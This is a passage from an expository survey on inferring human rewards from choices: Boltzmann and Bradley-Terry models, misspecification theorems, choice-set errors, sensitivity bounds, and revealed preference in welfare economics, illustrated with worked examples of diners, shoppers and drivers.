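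Researchers can also use a network for only one part of a structured model. In the reward models used to train chatbots, the network computes the reward and Bradley-Terry serves as the planner. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) describes a travel model called TasteNet-MNL, in which a network uses each traveller's characteristics to set their coefficients for things like time and cost, so the value of time can differ from person to person. But the logit formula still turns those values into choices, so if travellers misjudge how long a bus takes, the error ends up in the reward the model infers for them.

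A network can instead model the bias, as in Peterson and colleagues' version of prospect theory. If the probability distortions it learned are mistakes, a learner can discard them and keep the values people place on money, but the network's accuracy doesn't show that the distortions are mistakes.

The two parts of any such division are hard to keep separate. In the diner's case, a flexible enough default term could explain all the lunches and leave nothing for the reward to explain. L-MNL, a travel model, avoids this by giving the parts different inputs. An ordinary formula handles the variables whose effects researchers want to interpret, and a network handles the rest. Villarraga and Daziano let both parts use the same inputs but penalise the size of the network's contribution. They also fit the simple part first, so the model falls back on it when the data don't support anything more complicated.

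Wang, Sun and colleagues separate the parts more strictly. They fit a logit model whose time and cost coefficients can only be negative, freeze those coefficients, and then add a correction based on Mitra's predictions. They warn against fitting the coefficients and the correction together, because the correction would absorb most of the signal and shrink the coefficients towards zero, leaving the value of time as a ratio of two tiny numbers.

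In the hybrid of logit and Mitra, raising a fare always lowers predicted demand, but only because Mitra's predictions stay fixed when the fare changes. If a planner reran Mitra with the new fare, predicted demand might not fall. On the Swiss data, the hybrid predicted 76.6% of choices correctly, nearly 13 percentage points more than logit alone. The researchers had frozen logit's coefficients before adding Mitra, so the inferred reward didn't change, and the value of time stayed at 79.7 francs an hour.

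## Simple models and the errors they can tolerate

The logit half of the hybrid with Mitra predicted worse but supplied the whole estimate of what travellers' time is worth. Milli and Dragan's literal robot predicted teachers' moves less well than its rival but inferred their rewards no worse. Defenders of simple models argue that such results are to be expected, because a simple model's restrictions are what allow it to give an answer about reward. A learner may therefore do better with a simple model even if a flexible one predicts better. But real people often don't fit these restrictions, and only some of the resulting errors are harmless.

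### What mistakes reveal

Suppose a diner chooses soup at 60% of lunches, curry at 30% and pie at 10%. If we assume only that the diner usually picks their favourite, we learn that they like soup best. Under the Boltzmann model we also learn how much more they like one dish than another, because the model assumes that people make large mistakes less often than small ones. The diner chooses curry three times as often as pie, so with $\beta$ set to 1, the reward for curry must be $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, higher than the reward for pie.

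*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves how much depends on this assumption. The paper considers an observer watching a person who is still finding out what they like, for example by trying different genres of film. In one version, the observer assumes only that the person's regret vanishes, meaning that how much worse they do on average than if they always took the best option shrinks towards zero. The person can make any pattern of mistakes along the way.

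The observer can then do nearly as well as the person by copying their last choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, copying adds at most 1 to the person's own total shortfall, however long it goes on. But the observer may learn nothing about how much the person values the other options. The proof uses the example of a person who always takes the first of $n$ options, which makes their choices perfectly predictable. This person has no regret whether the first option is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, or every option is worth $1/n$. Any estimate must be far from at least one of these two sets of rewards, and watching for longer doesn't help.

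In the other version, the person follows the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that improve over time. If $p(a)$ is the share of choices that went to option $a$ so far, the observer can estimate the rewards as

$$\hat r(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln p(a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} \ln p(a')\right)$$

This makes the rewards add up to zero, which is only a convention. The diner's rewards are then about 0.83 for soup, 0.14 for curry and −0.96 for pie. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the largest error across the options. If the person learns fast enough and keeps choosing every option from time to time, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero.

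The bound is looser when some option is rarely chosen. After 100 lunches, the typical error in $\ln p(a)$ is about 0.1 for a dish the diner takes half the time and about 1 for a dish they take 1% of the time. Someone who never makes mistakes therefore reveals as little about the worse options as the person who always takes the first option.

The Boltzmann model is useful here because it assumes a fixed relationship between the size of a mistake and how often people make it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't offer it as a realistic account of limited rationality, and they point out that a person who followed it exactly would have to estimate the rewards perfectly.

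### Precise but wrong

The formula above returns a reward for any set of choice shares in which every option is chosen some of the time, even if the person choosing doesn't follow the Boltzmann model. In that case, the result may not be the person's actual reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* gives a similar warning for sequences of choices.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a similar calculation for the Bradley-Terry model. It takes the log odds of preference for each pair of responses and finds the scores whose differences come closest to those log odds. Suppose the log odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and only 0.5 for A over C. Under Bradley-Terry, the last figure should be 2, the sum of the first two. The calculation returns scores of 0.5 for A, 0 for B and −0.5 for C, whose differences match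 none of the three log odds.

Testing predictions would reveal this failure, but not every failure. A false model can fit perfectly, as the Boltzmann model did for the diner whose salad was already on the tray. So an answer's precision is no evidence that it is right, and a good fit is only weak evidence.

### Which wrong models are harmless

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, two computer scientists at Oxford, worked out which false assumptions a learner can get away with in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let $f$ be the observation model that the learner assumes and $g$ the process by which the person's reward really produces their behaviour. If the true reward is $R$, the learner observes $g(R)$ and settles on a reward $\hat R$ that would explain it:

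$$f(\hat R) = g(R)$$

The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if $\hat R$ is equivalent to $R$ for every true reward $R$. The definition also requires that $\hat R$ is equivalent to $R$ when $f$ is correct, and that the person never does anything $f$ rules out. The definition assumes unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two rewards are equivalent. The weaker one requires only that they have the same best policies, which is enough for a machine that can always find and carry out the best policy. The stronger one requires that they rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy is unavailable or too hard to compute.

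| Assumed model | Finds the best policies if | Ranks all policies correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | No guarantee, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | The person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only the weight on randomness is wrong |

The optimal model is the most fragile. A learner that assumes people never make mistakes treats everything they do as a best action, so one kind of lapse is enough to mislead it. It can't recover the full ranking even from a perfect planner, because someone who always takes the best action doesn't show how they would rank the others. (The only exception is a single choice between two actions.)

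The Boltzmann model tolerates much more. Suppose a diner chooses a main course, then whether to have dessert, then which queue to join. They follow the Boltzmann formula for 92% of their choices and pick at random for the rest. A learner that doesn't know about the random choices gets every difference in reward wrong:

| Choice | How often | True difference | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|---|
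| Pasta over salad | 95% | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Dessert over none | 85% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Short queue over long | 85% | 2.0 | 1.7 |

The learner still finds the best lunch, which is pasta and dessert from the short queue. But if the diner has to give up either the pasta or both the dessert and the short queue, they would rather keep the pasta, because it is worth 4.5 to them and the other two are worth 4.0 together. The learner estimates these values at 2.9 and 3.5, so it gives up the pasta.

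If we need the full ranking, the model can be wrong only about $\beta$, because a wrong $\beta$ just rescales every reward. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if a model meets the chosen standard when it is correct, it tolerates exactly those processes that turn each reward into the behaviour the model would predict for an equivalent reward. The model's tolerance therefore comes from its sensitivity to something that doesn't matter, in this case the overall scale of the rewards.

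In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) expect many other models to share this tolerance. They prove that a continuous model unaffected by the overall size of rewards must predict the same behaviour for every reward.

However, $\beta$ must be the same in every situation. If the diner thinks hard about main courses and hardly at all about desserts, the learner can find the best lunch but may rank the other lunches wrongly.

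The Boltzmann model can tolerate mistakes only if the best action is still the most common one. This is the more serious restriction because a strong bias can violate it. In the earlier example, a diner who prefers pasta by 1 but feels a pull of 2 towards the default, salad, takes salad 73% of the time. Similarly, Alice valued the café more but went into the doughnut shop.

### Two models that share a formula

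The maximum causal entropy model, which adds a bonus for spreading out choices, is the same as the Boltzmann model for one-off choices. The two differ for sequences of choices. Skalse and Abate's version of the Boltzmann model values each action as if the person will choose perfectly from then on, while the maximum causal entropy model also counts the bonus for spreading out later choices.

Suppose a walker can turn left towards one restaurant worth 1, or right towards a food court with three stalls worth 0.5 each. With $\beta$ set to 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann walker turns left 62% of the time, because the best meal is there. With a weight of 1 on randomness, an entropy-maximising walker values the right turn at

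$$\ln(3e^{0.5}) \approx 1.6$$

and so turns right 65% of the time. In the economists' version, three stalls give the walker three chances that something will appeal that day.

A Boltzmann learner that watched the entropy-maximising walker would wrongly conclude that the walker prefers the meal on the right. Both models are simple and standard, and they make the same predictions about one-off choices.

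### Wrong about patience or consequences

None of the three models tolerates a mistaken discount factor or a mistaken account of where actions lead. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) showed that even a small error of this kind can have more than a small effect on which policies look best. Skalse and Abate had at first assumed that the effect would be small.

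The measure of distance between two rewards first removes differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies, such as potential shaping and overall size. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. The theorem shows that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, a learner using any of these models can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

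The earlier walk through the park shows why. One person is an ordinary walker, and the other gets an extra 900 for entering the park and loses 1,000 on leaving it a step later. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the two amounts cancel out as before and both people take the same routes. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.91 therefore infers the same reward for both. But at 0.91 the loss counts for 910, which leaves the second person with a net penalty of 10 for visiting the park. The ordinary walker has no such penalty, so the inferred reward must be wrong about at least one of them.

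Few people have such strong and almost exactly opposite feelings about a park. If the extra reward were 4.5 and the later loss 5, the same error would shift the comparison by only 0.05, which would matter only if the routes were almost tied. These theorems concern the worst case, and Skalse and Abate say that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid it. It is difficult to do this without also ruling out the true reward. Skalse and Abate also note that published estimates of how much people discount the future vary fairly widely, so a learner can't expect to know the right discount factor exactly.

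Errors about the consequences of actions can be worse. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who tries to move right ends up moving right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one person gets a reward of 1 for any of these moves, while another gets 2 for each diagonal but loses 1 for moving straight right. Both average 1 from trying to move right, and we can choose the rewards for the other directions so that the two people always behave alike. A learner that assumes the floor isn't slippery will infer that both like moving straight right, even though the second person dislikes it.

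Skalse and Abate also considered small errors of any kind in the observation model. Premise 3 would hold if a sufficiently close observation model always gave a nearly correct reward. They prove that this is true only if very different rewards always produce clearly different behaviour, and no continuous model has this property.

A diner who prefers salad by 0.01 takes it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers pasta by 0.01 takes salad 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in the observation model is therefore enough to make us infer the opposite preference. The mistake is almost harmless here, since neither diner cares much which dish they get. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't restore the guarantee, because a reward can contain large numbers that almost cancel out. Hong and colleagues reached a more encouraging result, but under stronger conditions.

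### Options the person never considered

The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over every option the person could have chosen, so the learner has to assume what those options were. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

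The researchers classified such errors by whether the person had considered the best option and by how the robot's assumed set of options overlapped with the person's. They then simulated people showing a robot how to cross a small grid with patches of lava. For each type of error, they ran 24 tests with randomly chosen sets of routes and measured how much worse the robot did than if it had known the person's real options.

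| Did the person consider the best route? | Routes the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's, plus others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's, plus others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's, plus others | 0.23 |
| No | Some of the person's, plus others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero for every type, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The top two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average loss is exactly zero if the person would make the same choice from either set and each set is equally likely to be the person's. Under those conditions, a wrong assumption is as likely to help as to hurt.

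The large average in the bottom row comes from a few very bad results, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example, the person had thought of only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route and several shorter, safer ones, but not the route the person had rejected. The person therefore seemed to have chosen the worst route available, so the robot inferred that they wanted long journeys and as much lava as possible, when they actually wanted the opposite. A different robot, whose set also included the rejected route, correctly inferred that the person disliked lava, but still wrongly inferred that they liked long journeys.

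Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, so that the robot's set is more likely to include whatever the person rejected. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help with the peanuts, because the shopper had only one packet in mind and so rejected nothing. The researchers also acknowledge that people's real options aren't random. In a separate test with a more realistic bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and overlooked one that avoided the lava altogether. That small difference led to a loss of 0.67.

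A version of the peanut example shows how a model that predicts worse can be better for inference. Suppose the cheap packet is worth 2 more to the shopper, who notices it on 20% of trips and then follows the Boltzmann formula with $\beta$ set to 1. They buy the expensive packet 82% of the time. Compare two learners:

- The first assumes the shopper always sees both packets. It fits the purchases perfectly, with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.47, and infers that the expensive packet is worth 1.5 more.
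- The second assumes the shopper notices the cheap packet on only 10% of trips. It can't explain why they buy it 18% of the time, so it scores 0.49. But it correctly infers that they prefer the cheap one, although it greatly exaggerates by how much.

The second learner does better at inference because someone told it that shoppers overlook things. The purchases themselves favour the first learner.

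### Relaxing the harmless assumptions

These results suggest keeping a simple model's structure but relaxing its link function, the exact formula that turns a difference in reward into a choice probability. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong link can bias the inferred rewards, and develops ways to train a language model on preferences without specifying the link. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) proposes a method that assumes only that the link is monotone, and alternates between estimating the link and estimating each option's strength. Given enough comparisons, a method like this could detect that a diner sometimes picks at random, and correct the estimated sizes of the differences in reward.

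However, a flexible curve wouldn't help with the peanuts or the salad already on the tray. As long as the curve rises with the difference in reward, the learner will conclude that the person prefers whatever they take more often.

How accurate a simple model needs to be therefore depends on how the learner will use the reward. A Boltzmann learner can be wrong about how often people make mistakes and the exact shape of the curve, and still find the best policy in the situation where it gathered the data. To weigh one good thing against another, it needs the correct shape of the curve, and people must be equally careful in every situation. For either purpose, it needs correct information about which options people considered, where they thought their actions would lead, how much they discount the future, and whether they usually choose what is best for them.

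Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to which of these assumptions is wrong. A learner with the wrong fixed curve may still find the best policy despite predicting badly. A learner can also predict perfectly but recommend the wrong peanuts because it is wrong about what the shopper noticed.

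## How much inferred rewards change when the model is wrong

A wrong model of people can make a learner recommend the wrong peanuts, but that example doesn't show how often such errors happen or how large they are. Premise 3, that a closer observation model gives a more accurate reward, might fail in contrived cases and still be a good guide in ordinary ones. Researchers need to know the true reward to test this, so they have used simulated people, volunteers playing games with stated payoffs, and language models with written instructions about what to value.

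### A tiny error with a large effect

Hong and colleagues looked for a limit on how far a small error in the observation model can distort the inferred reward. In their setup, the reward depends on one or more unknown numbers $\theta$, such as the value of reaching a goal, and the learner estimates $\theta$ by maximum likelihood. They measured the error in the observation model by the model's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the person's true choice probabilities, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true $\theta$.

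Their first theorem is discouraging. It covers problems where people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal. Take any assumed model, any record of choices and any margin of error, however small. There is a possible person whose choice probabilities stay within that margin in every situation and for every reward, but whose true reward is at least half as far from the inferred one as any two candidate rewards are from each other. (The paper states a stronger bound, half of the largest *squared* distance, but this can't hold when the inferred $\theta$ is in the middle of its range.)

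The paper's example is a single choice of a number $a$ between 0 and 1, which we can picture as the setting of a shower dial running from cold to hot. The reward, $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, is highest at $a = \theta$, so $\theta$ is the person's favourite setting. The learner assumes a Boltzmann model, which the person follows unless their favourite setting is below 0.001. In that case, they are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to choose a setting in one tiny stretch of the dial, which we can place at the hot end.

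The learner sees one shower, with the dial fully hot, and infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. The correct answer is close to 0, because only people who like cold water have this quirk. If the stretch covers a trillionth of the dial, these people use it about once in 1,700 showers, and the model's divergence from their behaviour is only about 0.01.

The theorem requires every recorded choice to be the person's most probable one. The hot setting qualifies because no other point on the dial has a higher probability density, but it isn't typical of the person, who chooses it in only one shower out of 1,700. Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial because it puts the person's quirk exactly where the data are, and they think it is unlikely to occur in practice.

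### When the error stays in proportion

Their second theorem gives a reason for optimism. If $p$ is the person's true choice probabilities and $q$ the model's, both calculated at the true reward, then under certain conditions:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(p \,\|\, q)\big]$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the inferred value, $\theta^*$ is the true one, and the average on the right is over the situations the person encounters. Halving the divergence halves the largest possible squared error.

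The number $c$ comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Under this condition, the curve of the log probability that a model gives to a choice, plotted against $\theta$, must bend downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least $c$.

The bound is easiest to understand with unlimited data. At the true reward, the model's average log score falls short of the best possible score by exactly the divergence. Changing $\theta$ can improve the score by at most that amount, since no model scores higher on average than the true choice probabilities. Because the score curve bends downwards, a peak far from the true reward would require a larger improvement than this.

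To apply this to the cafeteria diner, suppose salad's reward minus pasta's is between −2 and 2, and the learner uses a Boltzmann model with no term for the default. The curvature is then at least 0.105. Each diner below takes the salad 73% of the time, so the learner infers a difference of 1 for all of them.

| True reward difference | Default effect | Divergence at the true reward | Largest error the bound allows | Actual error |
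|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.46 | 2.97 | 2 |

The bound holds for every diner, but we can't use it if we only have a record of lunches. The learner's fitted model predicts 73% for each diner, which is exactly right. The divergence in the third column instead compares the diner's choices with what the model would predict given the true reward. Choice benchmarks don't record that reward, so a good score on them doesn't show that this divergence is small.

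A smaller divergence also doesn't guarantee a smaller error. For the first diner, who has no bias, a learner that wrongly sets $\beta$ to 0.5 has a divergence of 0.026 and infers a difference of 2. A learner that wrongly assumes a default effect of 0.6 has a slightly larger divergence, 0.032, but infers 0.4, which is closer to the truth. Hong and colleagues' theorem shows only that refining the model lowers the upper limit on the error, although they write that it will monotonically improve the reward under their conditions.

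### When the condition fails

Roughly, strong log-concavity means that if raising $\theta$ makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. This seems natural, since someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

Planning can violate it, though. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where moving up is worth the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$. Moving up is the best action only when $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6. If someone moves up, $\theta$ could be in either range, and a slight error in the learner's model could make it infer the wrong one.

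The theorem also assumes that the reward is identifiable. Hong and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, and make it because they regard identifiability as a separate question from sensitivity to a wrong model. In practice the two are hard to separate. If the diner's model includes an unknown default effect, many combinations of reward and default effect fit equally well. The curve is flat between them, so $c$ is zero and the theorem gives no bound. Making a model more realistic can therefore remove the guarantee.

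This also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's finding that a slightly wrong discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, since their proof relies on different rewards that produce the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor causes, but only loosely. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.91, their upper bound is 4.4, whereas a model that treats two options as equally likely never has a divergence above 0.69.

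### Grids, spacecraft and ten people

Hong and colleagues then tested whether ordinary biases cause large errors. In their first experiments, simulated people crossed 8-by-4 grids containing lava. Reaching the goal was worth 3, and stopping at a nearer waypoint was worth 1. On 30% of moves, they slipped in an unintended direction. The learner inferred the value of the goal while assuming people planned well apart from some noise.

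Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was safer. Others discounted the future too steeply and settled for the waypoint. As each bias grew stronger, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the divergence. The same misjudgement about slipping caused a larger error in one grid than in the others, but it also caused a larger divergence there.

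The next experiments used Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The learner had to infer where the pad was. The simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. Their actions were continuous, as in the discouraging theorem, but again small divergences didn't lead to large errors.

Finally, Hong and colleagues trained a model to imitate the combined play of ten people on a version of the game with simpler controls. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they reached a pad that was off to one side. Hong and colleagues treated the imitation as the true person and gave the learner observation models that mixed it with a near-optimal pilot in different proportions. As the imitation's share increased, both the divergence and the error in the inferred location fell.

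This result is encouraging, but the design of the experiments makes success likely. Each model in the series is a step along a straight path to the correct one. Researchers looking for a better predictor have no such path, and may improve its score by capturing patterns that carry no information about reward, as may have happened with Milli and Dragan's mixture model. The learner also had to infer only one unknown number in each experiment.

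### Biases that reveal more than good planning

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared different kinds of bias entirely in simulation. They point out that experimenters working with real people would have to infer those people's true rewards, and might use wrong assumptions about bias to do it.

The eight biases, including Boltzmann noise, each change one part of the Bellman equation, the standard rule for planning. Under this rule, the value of a situation is the immediate reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of what follows. An optimist, for example, exaggerates the probability of good outcomes, and a short-sighted person looks only a few steps ahead.

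The simulated people made up to 30 choices in each of 20 random problems with 64 possible rewards. Chan and colleagues told the learner exactly which bias each person had, and scored it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Given enough choices, seven of the eight biases could, at the right strength, lead to better inferences than perfect planning, although Chan and colleagues had expected perfect planners to be the easiest to learn from.

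A driving simulation shows why. A driver approaches slower traffic, and the learner must infer which of four rewards the driver has. The rewards differ in how much they weight speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead merge between two other cars whatever their reward, so their behaviour reveals almost nothing about it. Drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead do the same if they care little about speed, but go off the road to overtake if they care a lot.

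| Steps the driver plans ahead | Average log loss for the true reward | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With four candidates, 25% is what the learner would get by ignoring the driver altogether.

These gains depend on knowing the bias. When the learner assumed that everyone followed a Boltzmann model with $\beta$ set to 10, its inferences became much worse, far more than they varied between correctly modelled biases. Its log loss could even exceed 4.16, the loss from ignoring all behaviour and keeping a prior of 64 equally likely rewards, which means it was confidently wrong.

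In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to take into account. A Boltzmann learner assumes that the person considered both, and infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

The learner didn't need a perfect model, however. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. The same was true of a learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and steep discounting. These results support modelling biases, but Chan and colleagues chose the kind of bias for the learner and didn't test whether a search for the most predictive model would have found it.

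### Regret and total reward

The best evidence from real people is still the delivery game of Knox and colleagues, where the regret model beat the usual total-reward model at both prediction and inference. For a stretch of driving with no random events, regret is

$$V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards along the way} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V$ is the best total still achievable from a given position. Suppose each step costs 1 and two cars start five steps from their destination. After two steps, one car is three steps away and the other, having driven in the wrong direction, is seven steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. The first car has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first.

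Knox and colleagues compared the two models' predictions using the payoffs they had taught participants, adjusting only the overall scale. The losses of 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for total reward therefore measure accuracy at the true reward, as Hong and colleagues' theorem requires, but only if participants adopted those payoffs. The researchers paid everyone \$5 regardless of their answers. Of 143 participants, they excluded 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The remaining 50 participants' choices probably fit the assigned reward better than most people's would.

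The effect on the inferred rewards depended heavily on which comparisons the learner was trained on. With the full dataset, both models led to near-optimal driving. With only the first 1,437 preferences, the regret model led to a score of 0.999 and the usual model to a score of −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1.

The usual model failed because the two stretches of driving in each early comparison had the same number of steps. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes both totals equally, so under this model the comparisons can't show whether each step costs a dollar or earns one. If each step earns a dollar, a car can earn more by continuing to drive than by reaching its destination. Knox and colleagues fixed this by adding comparisons in which one drive ended earlier than the other. The 0.05 difference in predictive loss doesn't show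 that the choice of model can matter a lot with one set of comparisons and little with another.

On 100 other maps with the same payoffs, rewards inferred with the regret model did better than those inferred with the total-reward model for some sample sizes and about equally well for the rest. In simulations, though, the results were worse when the learner assumed regret and the simulated people judged by total reward than when the learner made the opposite mistake.

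A third model predicted people better still, with a loss of 0.548. It fitted separate weights for the start, the rewards along the way and the end, and the fitted weight on the start was only about half what regret implies. The paper reports that regret matched or beat two rival models at producing good driving, but doesn't make clear whether the third model was one of them. So we can't tell from the paper whether the third model's better predictions also came with better inferred rewards.

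### Mistaking advantage for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens if people judge by regret but the learner makes the usual assumption that they judge by total reward. The regret model adds up each step's advantage, which is zero for the best available step and negative for any other. The total-reward model uses the same formula with rewards in place of advantages, so a learner using it can fit these preferences perfectly by treating the advantages as rewards.

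In the example of the two cars, the learned rewards would be 0 for each step towards the destination and −2 for each step away, although the true reward for every step is −1. This does no harm in the same town, because the best route still scores highest. But if the destination moves, driving to the old one will still score highest under the learned rewards.

The same ambiguity arises when language models are fine-tuned on human feedback. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites a 2024 result that the most common fine-tuning method can be derived from either model of preference. Fitting the annotators' comparisons well therefore doesn't show whether the learned scores are rewards or advantages.

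### Language models with written preferences

More recent evidence comes from Abels and colleagues, who gave personas to three language models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). For 23 of the personas, they set numerical weights for money, inequality and the environment, then put those weights into words. The models played three games with a scripted partner whose strategy they knew.

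The observation model combined a reward based on these weights with several kinds of imperfect decision-making: Boltzmann noise, discounting, planning only one step ahead, repeating the previous action, and occasional random choices. Abels and colleagues fitted one version with the weights fixed at their intended values, adjusting only the decision-making part, and a second version in which the weights could change too. The second version predicted held-out choices better in all three games, on all six measures.

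The most predictive fit therefore differed from the intended preferences. If the intended preferences were the language models' true rewards, the fit that predicted best inferred those rewards less accurately, contrary to premise 3. But if the models never fully adopted their personas, the differences could reflect the models' true rewards.

These departures could be large. For the personas meant to care only about the environment, the intended weight on the environment was 1, but the average estimate was 0.98 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, 0.88 in one about contributing to a common fund, and 0.42 in one about a shared resource. If these personas had stable rewards, at least one estimate must be far off. If their rewards changed from game to game, premise 1 is doubtful, because there was no settled reward to infer.

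Estimates from one game generally agreed with those from another about as well as the intended weights did, and sometimes better, which suggests that some of the departures from the intended weights were real. But Abels and colleagues used the same reward formula and the same list of decision-making flaws in every game, so a mistake in either could have produced similar errors each time. They acknowledge that their method doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making.

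### What each study held fixed

These studies differ in who made the choices, how the researchers knew the reward, and what they changed.

| Study | Who chose | Source of the true reward | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, simulations | Simulated people | Set by the researchers | Strength of the bias |
| Hong and colleagues, human data | An imitation of ten people | Set by the game | How closely the model resembled the imitation |
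| Chan and colleagues | Simulated people | Set by the researchers | Kind and strength of bias, and the learner's model |
| Knox and colleagues | 50 people | Payoffs taught to participants | Formula linking reward to preference |
| Abels and colleagues | Language models | Written instructions | Whether the inferred weights could depart from the instructions |

Hong and colleagues' results don't conflict with those of Chan and colleagues, although they sound much more optimistic. Hong and colleagues compared the error in the reward with the divergence, while Chan and colleagues compared correct models with a standard wrong one, whatever the divergence between them. Chan and colleagues' random problems also had three unknown numbers instead of one. Their score had no limit on the penalty for a confident mistake, whereas the squared error in Hong and colleagues' experiments can't exceed the square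 of the range of candidate values.

The argument from predictive accuracy recommends choosing a model by its score on choices alone, then using it to infer a reward. None of the four studies tested this full procedure by comparing the resulting reward with the true one. Knox and colleagues came closest, but they used the true payoffs to score the models' predictions. Without those payoffs, they would have had to fit a separate reward under each model before scoring its predictions, and a learner that mistakes advantages for rewards can fit the preferences perfectly.

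## Separating mistakes from preferences in welfare economics

The experimenters in the previous section could check an inferred reward against the true one because they had set or taught it, but economists who advise governments can't. They usually judge a policy by what the people it affects would choose for themselves, a method called revealed preference. If commuters would pay $5 to save half an hour, then by this standard a train that saves them half an hour for $4 makes them better off.

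The method runs into trouble when choices depend on the frame, which is any feature of how the options are presented that we assume doesn't change what people value, such as which option is the default. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and a sum of money had a median valuation of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and then asked what they would sell it for had a median of $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same mug or the same money. An economist who wants to know what a mug is worth to these students has to decide which choices to count.

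### Ranking options without overruling anyone

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start by counting all of them. Their unambiguous choice relation ranks option $x$ above option $y$ only if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every menu } X \text{ containing both and every frame } d$$

Here $C(X,d)$ is the set of options the person would be willing to choose from menu $X$ in frame $d$.

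Suppose a cafeteria serves salad, pasta and liver, and puts one of them on each tray as the default. One customer never takes the liver if either of the other dishes is available, even when the liver is already on the tray. Between salad and pasta, this customer keeps whichever is on the tray. The relation ranks both salad and pasta above liver, but it does not rank salad against pasta, because the customer sometimes chooses each when the other is available.

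The relation can also handle some cyclic choices. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, but picks A when all three are available. The relation ranks A above B and B above C, but does not rank A against C. It can never produce a full cycle, because if A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, the person could not choose any of the three when all were available. Bernheim and Rangel assume that people always choose something (taking nothing can be one of the options). A researcher who had seen only choices between two options would find a cycle here, and most data for training chatbots consist of such choices.

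The relation never ranks another option on the menu above the one the person chose. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other ranking with this property ranks fewer pairs of options. But the relation may still rank only a few pairs, and adding frames can only remove rankings, because the person may reverse an earlier choice in a new frame.

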